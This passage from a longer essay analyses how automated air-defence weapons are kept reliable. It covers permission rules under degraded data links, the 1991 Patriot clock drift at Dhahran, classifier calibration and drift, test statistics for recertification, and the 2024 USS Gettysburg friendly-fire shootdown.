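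Oktenli also wants each permission tied to the evidence it was based on, so that it lapses if the target track, the navigation data or the software version changes before the weapon fires. Both earlier disasters show why. On *Vincennes*, a military signal apparently picked up near the runway was linked to an airliner that had already taken off. In 2003, the order to ready the Patriot launchers restored permission to fire at a supposed ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit an F/A-18.

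### A link that flickers

Suppose a gun defends a base against drones and fires automatically at anything unidentified. A data link supplies the positions of friendly aircraft, and after each interruption it needs five seconds to refresh them all. Under a symmetric rule, the gun has permission to fire automatically whenever the link is up. Under an asymmetric rule, it also loses permission as soon as the link drops, but regains it only after the link has stayed up for 15 seconds, the link's data has been checked and agrees with the base's radar, and an operator has given confirmation.

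| Second | Event | Symmetric rule | Asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Link is up | On | On |
| 10 | Link drops | Off | Off |
| 18 | Link returns | On | Off, count starts |
| 21 | Link drops | Off | Off, count resets |
| 26 | Link returns | On | Off, count starts |
| 28 | Link drops | Off | Off, count resets |
| 35 | Link returns and holds | On | Off, count starts |
| 40 | All friendly positions are up to date | On | Off |
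| 50 | Count reaches 15, radar agrees | On | Off, operator checks |
| 53 | Operator confirms | On | On |

At second 19, a friendly helicopter flying at 70 m/s comes within range. The link last reported its position nine seconds earlier, and the helicopter has since moved 630 m. The software fails to match the helicopter on the radar with the one in its records, so it treats the helicopter as unidentified. The gun fires under the symmetric rule but holds fire under the asymmetric rule.

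The symmetric rule allows a total of ten seconds of automatic fire on out-of-date positions, while the asymmetric rule allows none. However, the asymmetric rule also keeps the gun off for 13 seconds, from second 40 to second 53, when the positions are up to date. A drone at 50 m/s covers 650 m in that time, which the base can probably tolerate. A missile at 850 m/s covers 11 km, and could travel the whole distance from Phalanx lock-on to impact before permission is returned.

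The designer can avoid this by leaving one permission on throughout, which lets the gun fire automatically at objects faster than 250 m/s, provided no friendly jets are using the area. No helicopter flies that fast, so the gun doesn't need the link to tell a helicopter from a fast missile.

### Jamming a system into inaction

One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam the link continuously and attack while the gun is off. Oktenli answers that the enemy is already attacking sensors and communications, and that leaving the weapon with full authority doesn't defeat the jamming but only lets the weapon fire on worse evidence. He proposes that planners decide before the mission what the weapon may still do when it is degraded, such as tracking a target, moving, or attacking certain targets that several of its own sensors confirm.

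This reply is convincing for fast missiles, but less so for slow drones, which are harder to tell from friendly aircraft without the link. While the enemy jams, the operator has to approve each shot at a drone, and ten drones arriving together may be too many for the operator to handle. The commander could instead order friendly aircraft out of the area and leave the gun on automatic, since it would not need the link to avoid shooting them. But the base could not use its helicopters until the jamming stopped.

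An enemy could also exploit the waiting period. In the example, a one-second burst of jamming every 15 seconds would keep the count from reaching 15, though the jammer would transmit only 7% of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. He uses this to argue against systems that recover too quickly, but it is also an argument against a strict waiting rule.

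A more tolerant rule might require 15 good seconds out of the last 20. In the timeline, the count would still finish only at second 50, but the one-second bursts would no longer keep the gun off indefinitely. The drawback is that a single gap of up to five seconds would no longer trigger a new wait, and a helicopter at 70 m/s can move 350 m in that time.

Oktenli expects a short-range defence facing a mass attack to need a different recovery rule from a loitering munition near civilians, so he does not propose one number for every weapon. He argues from engineering practice and reports no trials. For future trials, he says testers should jam and deceive the system, plot which actions it may take at each moment, and check whether short bursts of interference can make it switch back and forth between holding fire and engaging.

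## Recalibration: keeping the system matched to the world

Recalibration means adjusting a system's clocks, sensors, thresholds or confidence scores so that they again match the world. Clocks and sensors have a true value to match, such as the correct time or the surveyed position of a hilltop. The best setting for a threshold, such as the speed above which software treats an object as a missile, depends on what else is flying. A learned classifier's confidence scores should match how often it is right, which people can check only on objects whose identity they know.

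### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a U.S. Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The attack also wounded 97 people, and the Army fired no Patriots at the missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, traced the failure to the software of one Patriot battery. Most of what follows comes from GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

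Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours. In the Gulf the Army left batteries at fixed sites, where they faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound.

When the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, Patriot's computer predicts where the object will be at the next scan. It then processes only the radar returns from the range gate, an area around that predicted point. If the object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud, but if the gate is in the wrong place, the system filters out the real missile.

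The prediction depends on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100…), but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out that the software kept 23 digits after the point. The lost digits amount to

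0.1 − stored value = 0.8 × 2⁻²³ ≈ 0.0000000954

or about one part in a million of 0.1. The calculated time fell behind by that many seconds at every tick. With 36,000 ticks in an hour, the error after h hours was

36,000 × h × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.00343 × h seconds

This matches the errors that GAO lists, together with the resulting shift of the range gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
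|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts correspond to a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s, but GAO elsewhere gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 mph, or 1,676 m/s. A Florida State University teaching page uses the lower speed and gets a shift of 46 m after eight hours instead of 55 m. At either speed, the gate was more than half a kilometre off after 100 hours.

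Skeel noticed that a slow clock should not have mattered. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are 0.3433 seconds behind, subtracting one from the other cancels almost all of the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves roughly 2 mm. But programmers had earlier added a more accurate way of converting clock time, to cope with fast missiles, and had not inserted it in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full error went into the prediction.

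Restarting the system cured the problem because it set the clock back to zero. It took 60 to 90 seconds.

### Two weeks of warning

On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Army officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without specifying how many hours that meant, and told them that a software change was coming.

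By 25 February the battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours. The corrected software arrived there the next day, after ten days during which the Army had to arrange wartime air and ground transport.

The Army already had enough information to tell crews how long Patriot could run before it needed a restart. Project officials said that Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours, and because the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours. GAO found that officials had not used the data to make this calculation. Restarting every eight hours would have taken each battery out of service for less than five minutes a day. A Scud could have arrived during a restart, but a battery that ran for 20 hours without restarting could not track Scuds.

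The fault was discovered because Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them for fear that they might shut the system down unexpectedly, and so lost their best source of evidence about how their own batteries were performing.

A correct clock might not have saved the people in the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds even when it tracked them. But with the clock error, the battery never engaged, so it had no chance of stopping the missile.

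When an error grows at a steady, known rate, the maintenance interval follows from a simple division:

longest safe interval = largest tolerable error ÷ growth of the error per hour

At 6.87 m per hour, the Patriot gate drifts 137 m in 20 hours, and a careful commander would restart well before that. The interval has to be measured in running hours, because a monthly check of a freshly restarted battery would have missed the problem.

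### Thresholds and the mix of traffic

A threshold that is right in one place can be wrong in another, even if the software and sensors work as before. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. The table compares 10,000 tracks in a heavy air battle, where one in ten is hostile, with 10,000 near a quiet border, where one in a thousand is.

| | Air battle | Quiet border |
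|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 1,000 | 10 |
| True alarms (99% of hostile tracks) | 990 | 9.9 |
| Harmless tracks | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| False alarms (1% of harmless tracks) | 90 | 99.9 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 990 ÷ 1,080 ≈ 92% | 9.9 ÷ 109.8 ≈ 9% |

An operator who learned to trust the alarms in the air battle and still trusted them at the border would be wrong about ten times in eleven. Whether a 9% chance that the alarm is right justifies firing depends on what the object might be. By the earlier rule for comparing expected deaths, 9% would have been enough for a ship in *Stark*'s position facing a lone fighter, where the threshold was 3%, but not for *Vincennes* if the object might be an airliner, where the threshold was 45%.

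Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the border alarms true, but it also makes the classifier miss more attackers. Suppose the classifier gives each track a score, and the scores of hostile and harmless tracks form two bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold until 92% of the border alarms are true again would make the classifier miss about 20% of hostile tracks instead of 1%. The border unit may do better to leave the threshold alone and have a person examine each alarm, since it gets only about 110 alarms per 10,000 tracks, compared with 1,080 for the unit in the air battle.

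Medical researchers have studied the same effect on real classifiers. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), software recommended a needle biopsy for suspicious lumps. When the researchers assumed that 5% of lumps were cancerous, 29% of the recommendations were correct, and when they assumed 70%, 95% were correct. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that changes in the base rate, the share of cases that are positive, led to misleading confidence scores and poor decision rules across 30 medical imaging tasks. It proposes estimating the new base rate, recalibrating the scores and then resetting the decision rule.

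A unit can estimate the base rate without identifying every track. If s is the share of hostile tracks that raise an alarm, f the share of harmless ones that do, and a the share of all tracks that do, then

base rate = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the air battle 10.8% of tracks raise an alarm, so the estimated share of attackers is (0.108 − 0.01) ÷ 0.98, or one in ten. The method is sensitive to small errors when attackers are rare. If the true false-alarm rate at the border were 1.1% instead of the assumed 1%, the estimate would be one in 500 rather than one in 1,000.

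Broad criteria for classifying missiles contributed to the Tornado shootdown of 2003. Narrower criteria would have suited Iraq, but someone would have had to widen them again before the battery faced a different enemy.

### Confidence scores under new conditions

A classifier is well calibrated if, among the tracks it labels hostile with 80% confidence, about 80% are hostile. Engineers often correct an overconfident classifier with temperature scaling. They divide its raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, and choose the constant that best fits a set of examples with known answers. With two classes and a constant of 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 88%. The top-ranked label stays the same, so the method cannot correct a wrong identification.

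If only the base rate has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Suppose engineers calibrated a classifier where one track in ten was hostile, and it now gives 90% confidence, or odds of 9:1, that a track at the quiet border is hostile. Only one track in 1,000 is hostile there, so the base-rate odds have fallen from 1:9 to 1:999, a factor of 9/999. Multiplying the classifier's odds by that factor gives about 0.08:1, or 7.5% confidence. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states that this kind of correction requires objects of each class to look as they did before.

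A new type of drone breaks that condition. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes, then tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. The classifiers made many more mistakes, but their confidence fell much less than their accuracy. The table gives the results for one widely used type of network. The gap in the last column is the average difference, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy.

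| Test images | Accuracy, familiar → new subtypes | Confidence, familiar → new subtypes | Gap on new subtypes, before → after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 broad categories | 91% → 61% | 93% → 82% | 21.7 → 17.8 |
| Man-made objects | 84% → 45% | 88% → 72% | 26.5 → 18.7 |
| Wild species | 76% → 64% | 87% → 83% | 19.3 → 8.3 |

Blurring or otherwise degrading familiar images until accuracy fell as much as it did on new subtypes lowered confidence by 17 points on average, compared with 10 for the new subtypes. Falling confidence might therefore give an operator some warning when rain or jamming degrades a picture, but less when the picture is clear and the object is new. Temperature scaling closed most of the calibration gap when Su and colleagues chose the constant using the new subtypes themselves, but a unit can do that only after it has collected and identified examples of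 them. Training on more subtypes per category also helped. The study used photographs, so the exact numbers do not carry over to radar.

In other recent experiments, too, corrections fitted to old conditions did little under new ones. For models that read satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed the calibration error on cloudy ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that when conditions changed severely, some models were worse calibrated after correction than before.

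Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, from satellite pictures to mammograms. Calibration under changed conditions improved when they averaged several models, started from large pre-trained ones, or, for single models, added a few unrelated images to the calibration set. Newer methods designed for changed conditions were not reliably better than simple ones. Better calibration in new conditions often came with worse calibration in the original setting, which matters to a force that may move a battery from one theatre to another and back.

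Engineers can also reweight old examples so that those resembling the new conditions count for more. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this can work if the old data cover the new conditions and the same input still means the same thing. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, warn that reweighting becomes unstable when the old and new data differ greatly. They also show that a change in the inputs does not always worsen calibration, so a unit that sees unfamiliar traffic should check whether its system is still calibrated before adjusting it.

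### Detecting drift without the answers

Drift is a growing mismatch between a system and the conditions in which it is used, whether the system or the conditions changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives an example from Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing imagery with machine learning. Maven's vision models had been trained on images of Afghanistan and were of little use for following refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until the programme added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Maven's users could see that it was failing, but an air defence crew may not notice drift because it may never learn what most of the tracks on its screen were.

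Even without knowing objects' true identities, engineers can compare today's inputs and scores with those from a period when the system worked well. Tan, Shih and Yang (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, adapt statistical process control, which factories use to detect when a machine's output strays outside its normal range. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out that such methods can flag harmless changes. For example, migrating birds may change the radar picture every autumn without causing any misidentifications.

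*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to flag only harmful changes. It creates many slightly different versions of a classifier and measures how often the main one disagrees with the version that differs from it most on familiar data. Repeating this on many samples gives a normal range. In use, the method raises an alarm if disagreement on a new batch exceeds, say, 95% of the earlier values. If nothing has changed, a daily check at that setting gives a false alarm about once every 20 days. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method detects harmful changes, but only under assumptions about how the data have changed. It can also miss a fault that causes the same errors in all the versions.

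One type of drift does not change a system's inputs. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four monitors on records of 1.37 million loans. The monitors responded when he distorted the information about borrowers, but registered exactly zero change when he changed only which loans went bad, because none used the outcomes. A military system would face the same problem if enemy attack drones, flying at the height and speed of friendly helicopters, replaced some of the usual helicopter traffic. The radar tracks would look the same as last month's, even though some were now hostile.

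To detect that kind of drift, a unit needs to know the true identities of at least some of the aircraft it tracks. Friendly flights are the easiest source because their operators keep logs. Suppose a battery compares its labels with the logs of 300 friendly flights and investigates if it has called seven or more of them hostile. If the system mislabels 1% of friendly flights as hostile, the battery has about a 3% chance of investigating needlessly. If that rate has tripled, the battery has about an 80% chance of detecting the problem, even if it has never fired. This comparison measures only errors on friendly aircraft. To learn about missed attackers, the unit has to examine wreckage, check other sensors or fly its own test drones.

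### What recalibration can break

An enemy who knows that a system learns from recent data can try to influence that data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which is about fraud, distinguishes attackers who keep their activity looking normal from those who corrupt what the software learns. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that an opponent could manipulate training data so that a targeting algorithm consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, or the reverse. Neither the operator nor the software would detect the error in real time, because the software would be working as trained.

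An enemy can exploit automatic recalibration even by doing nothing. Suppose a base's software re-estimates the share of tracks that are hostile every week, and the enemy stays away for a month. The estimate falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, and a track that would have scored 90% now scores 7.5%. If the gun fires automatically only above 45%, it will not fire automatically at such a track when the first real attack comes. The past month's average is a poor guide to a day when intelligence expects a raid, so a person should be able to set the base rate directly and should have to approve any large automatic change. The GGE's draft rule against weapons altering their own mission parameters supports the same conclusion, though it is debatable whether a base-rate estimate is a mission parameter.

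A change meant to improve a system can introduce a fault. At Dhahran, the clock error did no harm until programmers improved part of the software that used it. Engineers therefore need to retest a system after changing it, but the system in the field keeps running with the old fault while they do. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation shut a battery down for at least one to two hours. Restarting a battery took at most 90 seconds and changed no code, so crews could have safely restarted theirs while they waited for the new version.

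## Recertification: what a fresh approval shows

After engineers change a system or its crew turns over, someone has to decide whether the force may keep using it. Recertification is a new formal finding, after tests and review, that a system or its crew is fit for a stated use. The software version, the installed system, the crew and the weapon's lawfulness each need a separate finding, and a ship can pass on three of them and still be unsafe because of the fourth.

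### Who approves what

The table outlines the usual arrangements in the U.S. Navy and Army.

| | Who approves | By what tests | How often | What triggers a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | Navy: NAVSEA. Army: the officials who grant a "materiel release", a finding that equipment is safe and suitable | Laboratory runs, simulation, reruns of old scenarios, a few live firings | Once per version | A new version or a serious fault |
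| Installed system | Navy: test engineers, in trials aboard the ship. Army: the unit and its technical inspectors | Tracking real aircraft, checking data links, firing at target drones | After building or a major refit, with routine checks in between | A new radar, new software, a major repair |
| Crew | Navy: fleet commanders. Army: commanders and evaluators in air defence units | Graded drills, simulators, group exercises | Navy: before each deployment. Army: at set intervals | Turnover, new equipment, a new mission |
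| Lawfulness | Each service's lawyers | Review of the design, the intended use and the test results | Before the force buys or fields the weapon | A change in what the weapon does or how the force will use it |

Approval of a software version covers every copy, but a copy can still fail on one ship because of a bad antenna or a missing code. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had both a software problem, overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, and a local one, missing identification codes.

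A crew's approval goes out of date fastest. If each of the ten people in a watch team has a 3% chance of leaving in any month, the chance that the whole team is still together after six months is about 16% (0.97⁶⁰). A team whose membership has changed may still be competent, but its current members have not passed the test together.

The legal review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews, and DoD Directive 3000.09 adds conditions for autonomous weapons. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether a force can direct the weapon at a specific military target and whether the weapon causes needless suffering.

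Article 36 doesn't prescribe a test method or a date for a repeat review. The ICRC advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it in a way that alters its function, but it can be hard to tell when a software change has done that. The simplified Aegis rule described earlier permitted automatic fire only at objects that flew below 50 m and faster than 250 m/s. If an engineer lowered the speed limit to 150 m/s to catch slower missiles, an airliner like Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying at about 195 m/s, would meet the speed condition. Only the height limit would protect it. Although the engineer would have changed just one number and no hardware, a lawyer who had relied on both limits would have good reason to review the weapon again.

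### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n, or about 3/n.

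| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 engagements. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so they need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

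Short tests also let bad systems through. A weapon that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. Twenty trials would almost certainly expose a weapon that fails half the time, but 20 successes don't show that a weapon is nearly perfect.

### Why live firings never reach 3,000

Cost is the obvious obstacle. If an interceptor and its target drone together cost $3 million (an assumed figure), 3,000 firings would cost $9 billion. At one a day, the firings would take more than eight years, and the Navy would have replaced the software several times by then.

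Live firings are also a poor test of identification. Range officers clear the airspace first, so the weapon usually faces a target drone and hardly anything it should not hit. Even 3,000 successful interceptions under these conditions would provide little evidence of how often the software mistakes a friendly jet for a missile. To measure that, testers have to let real aircraft fly past while the weapon tracks them with its launchers locked.

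Such passes accumulate quickly, because a ship near an aircraft carrier may encounter 100 friendly flights a day, or 3,000 in a month. But flights on the same day share the same weather, routes and equipment faults, so they are not independent. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r measures how alike the results within a group are. With 100 flights a day and r = 0.1, the 3,000 passes are worth about 275 independent ones, and the error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1% instead of 0.1%.

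Even independent trials can miss a fault if they all leave out the condition that causes it. Patriot's clock error at Dhahran grew the longer the computer ran. Testers who restarted the computer before each one-hour trial would never have seen the range gate shift more than about 7 m, and could have recorded 3,000 successes.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can run thousands of engagements overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as an airliner crossing the line of fire during a missile raid. It can also repeat a rare event with small variations until the system fails. But it contains only what its builders put in.

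Suppose a weapon passes 30,000 simulated engagements and 20 live ones. The rate of faults that the simulator can reproduce could then plausibly be as high as 0.01%. For faults it can't reproduce, such as those from electromagnetic interference that nobody modelled, the only evidence is the 20 live trials. The rate of those faults could plausibly still be as high as 14%, and more simulation won't lower that figure. Testers have to compare the simulator with the real system wherever they can, and use their few live trials where they trust the simulator least.

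### Why a software change weakens old evidence

If a version passes 3,000 trials and its engineers then patch it, those trials still put an upper limit on the rate of faults that were already there, but not on the rate of faults the patch introduced. If the patched version passes another 100 trials, the rate of new faults could plausibly be as high as 3%, which is 30 times the limit the force had established before the patch.

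Engineers address this partly with regression testing, rerunning old tests to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. They can also show that a change affects only one isolated part of the program and test that part heavily. This argument is sound if the part really is isolated. In Patriot's clock software it wasn't, and improving one part turned a harmless error in another into a serious one.

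With learned software the isolation argument mostly fails, because retraining can alter every number in the model. Testers can rerun the old cases, but a model that still handles them correctly may have become worse at other cases. A force that updates its software every six months and can run 200 independent trials per version can never show by this method that the failure rate is below 1.5%, however many years it keeps testing.

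None of this is a reason to keep faulty software. Installing the new version at Dhahran was plainly right, because the old one had a known fault and the new one had only possible faults. The loss of evidence matters more when an update adds a convenience, such as a new display, to a system that was working well.

### The Pentagon's manual for testing AI

In December 2024, the US Department of Defense's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approved *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which sets the American rules for testing learned software in weapons. Operational testing means trying a system under realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. The manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including missile defence, and concentrates on supervised learning, in which software trains on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software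 learns by trial and error, until testing methods for them mature.

Its strongest provision requires testers to hold an independent set of test examples that developers never see, though the two groups may also share one set. The independent set must not overlap with any other and must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. A developer who has seen the test examples can unintentionally tune the software to them, and the score will then overstate how well the system will do in the field.

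The Department of Defense manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. In the terms used earlier, testers must measure whether N + D + A is less than E for real crews.

Programme managers must write down in advance which events after fielding will trigger retesting, and the test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the design or the environment. Testers must help detect data drift and support ways to disengage the system or revert to an earlier version. These requirements are sensible and match the faults that preceded Dhahran fairly closely. But the manual sets no minimum number of trials, no pass mark and no maximum interval between tests, and a manager under pressure to deliver could choose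 triggers that rarely occur.

The Pentagon's developmental testers examine systems while they are still being built. On their page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, they acknowledge that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

According to an article in Small Wars Journal (2025), programme managers can acknowledge problems found by a red team (testers who play the enemy), label them "acceptable risk" and field the system anyway. The article proposes making certification a binding condition of procurement and requiring an identification system to pass tests on allied and captured equipment, with spoofed sensors and with stale data. A binding rule would make poor results harder to ignore, but it would also delay a flawed defence that may still be better than none. Some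 route for urgent exceptions would therefore probably remain, and the rule's effect would depend heavily on how often officials used it.

### The cuts to the test office

Six months after the manual took effect, the office that issued it lost about half its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 people (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive) and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and argued that the cut would help the forces get weapons sooner.

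The order reduced the number of people outside the services who can examine a test plan, object that it is too easy, and report to Congress. It did not stop the testing, because the services' own test agencies plan and run most operational tests. Under the manual, the director also approves exceptions for the programmes on the office's oversight list. If that list had stayed the same length, each remaining person would have had about twice as many programmes to follow. The office can shorten the list, but then some programmes lose their outside examiner.

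Weaker oversight brings savings and faster approvals at once, but its harm is hard to observe. A weapon that passes an easy test looks the same on paper as one that passes a hard test, and the difference may appear only in combat years later. Hegseth could be right that some of the work was duplication, since several bodies test the same systems. But a service that wants a weapon is badly placed to judge its own tests, which is why Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983.

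### Certification instead of control

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, thinks people debating autonomous weapons have asked too much of operators and too little of testers. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she proposes replacing the demand for meaningful human control with a demand for "meaningful human certification".

Cummings starts from human error. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two U.S. Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard, even though a radar aircraft was supervising the area. One inquiry counted 130 human errors behind the accident. People were in control at every step, but under time pressure and with incomplete information. She adds that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act, which is why defensive systems already have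 authority to launch.

She would have people certify two things before a weapon is used:

- **The target.** A senior decision maker finds that it is legitimate, and under what conditions.
- **The design.** Objective testing shows that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances, and that it resists hacking.

In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard against buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. Automated weapons do not yet meet it against moving targets in a confused battle, because learned vision software fails on unfamiliar views. She cites a program that could recognise a school bus on the road but not one lying on its side. She wants manufacturers to lose their legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents, and she puts the burden of proof on them and on the services that buy from them. If a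 certified weapon made fewer mistakes than people, she argues, commanders would have a duty to use it.

Cummings concedes that nobody knows how to certify such a system, which is the most serious difficulty. The arithmetic above shows part of the reason. Suppose crews misidentify one target in 100 and a new weapon misidentifies one in 200. If passing requires 300 trials without a mistake, the better weapon will fail 78% of the time. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, testers would have to run about 2,000 trials and allow up to 12 mistakes. They would also need a reliable estimate of the crews' error rate, and there were far too few Patriot engagements in 2003 to provide one.

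Vision software has improved a good deal since 2019, but Su and colleagues still found large losses of accuracy on unfamiliar subtypes in their 2026 experiments. A certificate earned on known drones would not apply to a new drone model.

Another objection is that erring less often than crews on average is the wrong standard for a program. Scharre's argument about shared software implies that such a program may still make the same mistake in every battery at once. A certifier would therefore have to limit the errors the program could make on its worst plausible day as well as its average error rate.

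Another of her own cases shows that certifying targets can also go wrong. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, after the CIA supplied the wrong coordinates for a Yugoslav warehouse. The target was fixed and analysts had time to check it, so this was the kind of decision she trusts most. She replies that the line of accountability was at least clear. That helps an inquiry, but it doesn't protect the people in the building. A pilot or operator with a reason to doubt the target and the power to call off the attack might have protected them.

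Certification can also work alongside human control. Testers can certify that a crew is able to intervene, as the Pentagon's manual asks, and the ICRC regards testing as a precondition of meaningful control. Cummings aimed her proposal at offensive weapons, but her distinction between certain and uncertain targets also applies to defensive weapons. Prior certification can replace most of an operator's work against a sea-skimming missile far from other traffic, but in airspace full of returning jets it can do so only if it covers the state of the identification equipment at the time.

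### USS *Gettysburg*, 22 December 2024

In late 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships. The cruiser had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). Just before 2:30 a.m. local time on 22 December, it fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. The crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it, and the second missile narrowly missed the other jet.

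The Navy released a heavily redacted report a year later. In its own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, of cohesion in the carrier group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough when a colleague was making a mistake. The summary does not mention equipment, but journalists found a good deal about it in the report itself.

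#### Preparation

The crew and the carrier group had been through the Navy's approval process. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that a senior Navy official told reporters fleet commanders do not certify ships to deploy unless they are "manned, trained and equipped" for the mission. The official also said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled.

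The approval rested on little joint training. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a member of the group's staff told investigators they never had a chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It rejoined three days beforehand and took no part in planning that night's strike on Yemen. Several members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

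#### Identification faults

Friendly jets normally identify themselves to a ship by answering its electronic identification requests and by reporting their positions over Link 16, a shared data link. Both were unreliable on *Gettysburg*. Investigators quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* listed several intermittent identification faults, including out-of-date signals and signals that the ship's systems failed to match with radar tracks. Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks. On the night of the shooting, it was down for about three hours and came back more than two hours before the ship fired. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, writes that the ship already had known problems with both when it deployed.

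The watch that took over as the jets were returning did not know that the identification equipment was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The radar picture was also poor, because the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had a fault. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but this seems inconsistent with the faults listed in the same article.

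The Navy later found that other ships had the same identification problem. One officer told reporters that it existed "across the board", and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting Aegis deficiencies. Many approved ships had therefore been sailing with a version of this weakness, and testing one ship at a time can easily miss a shared fault of this kind.

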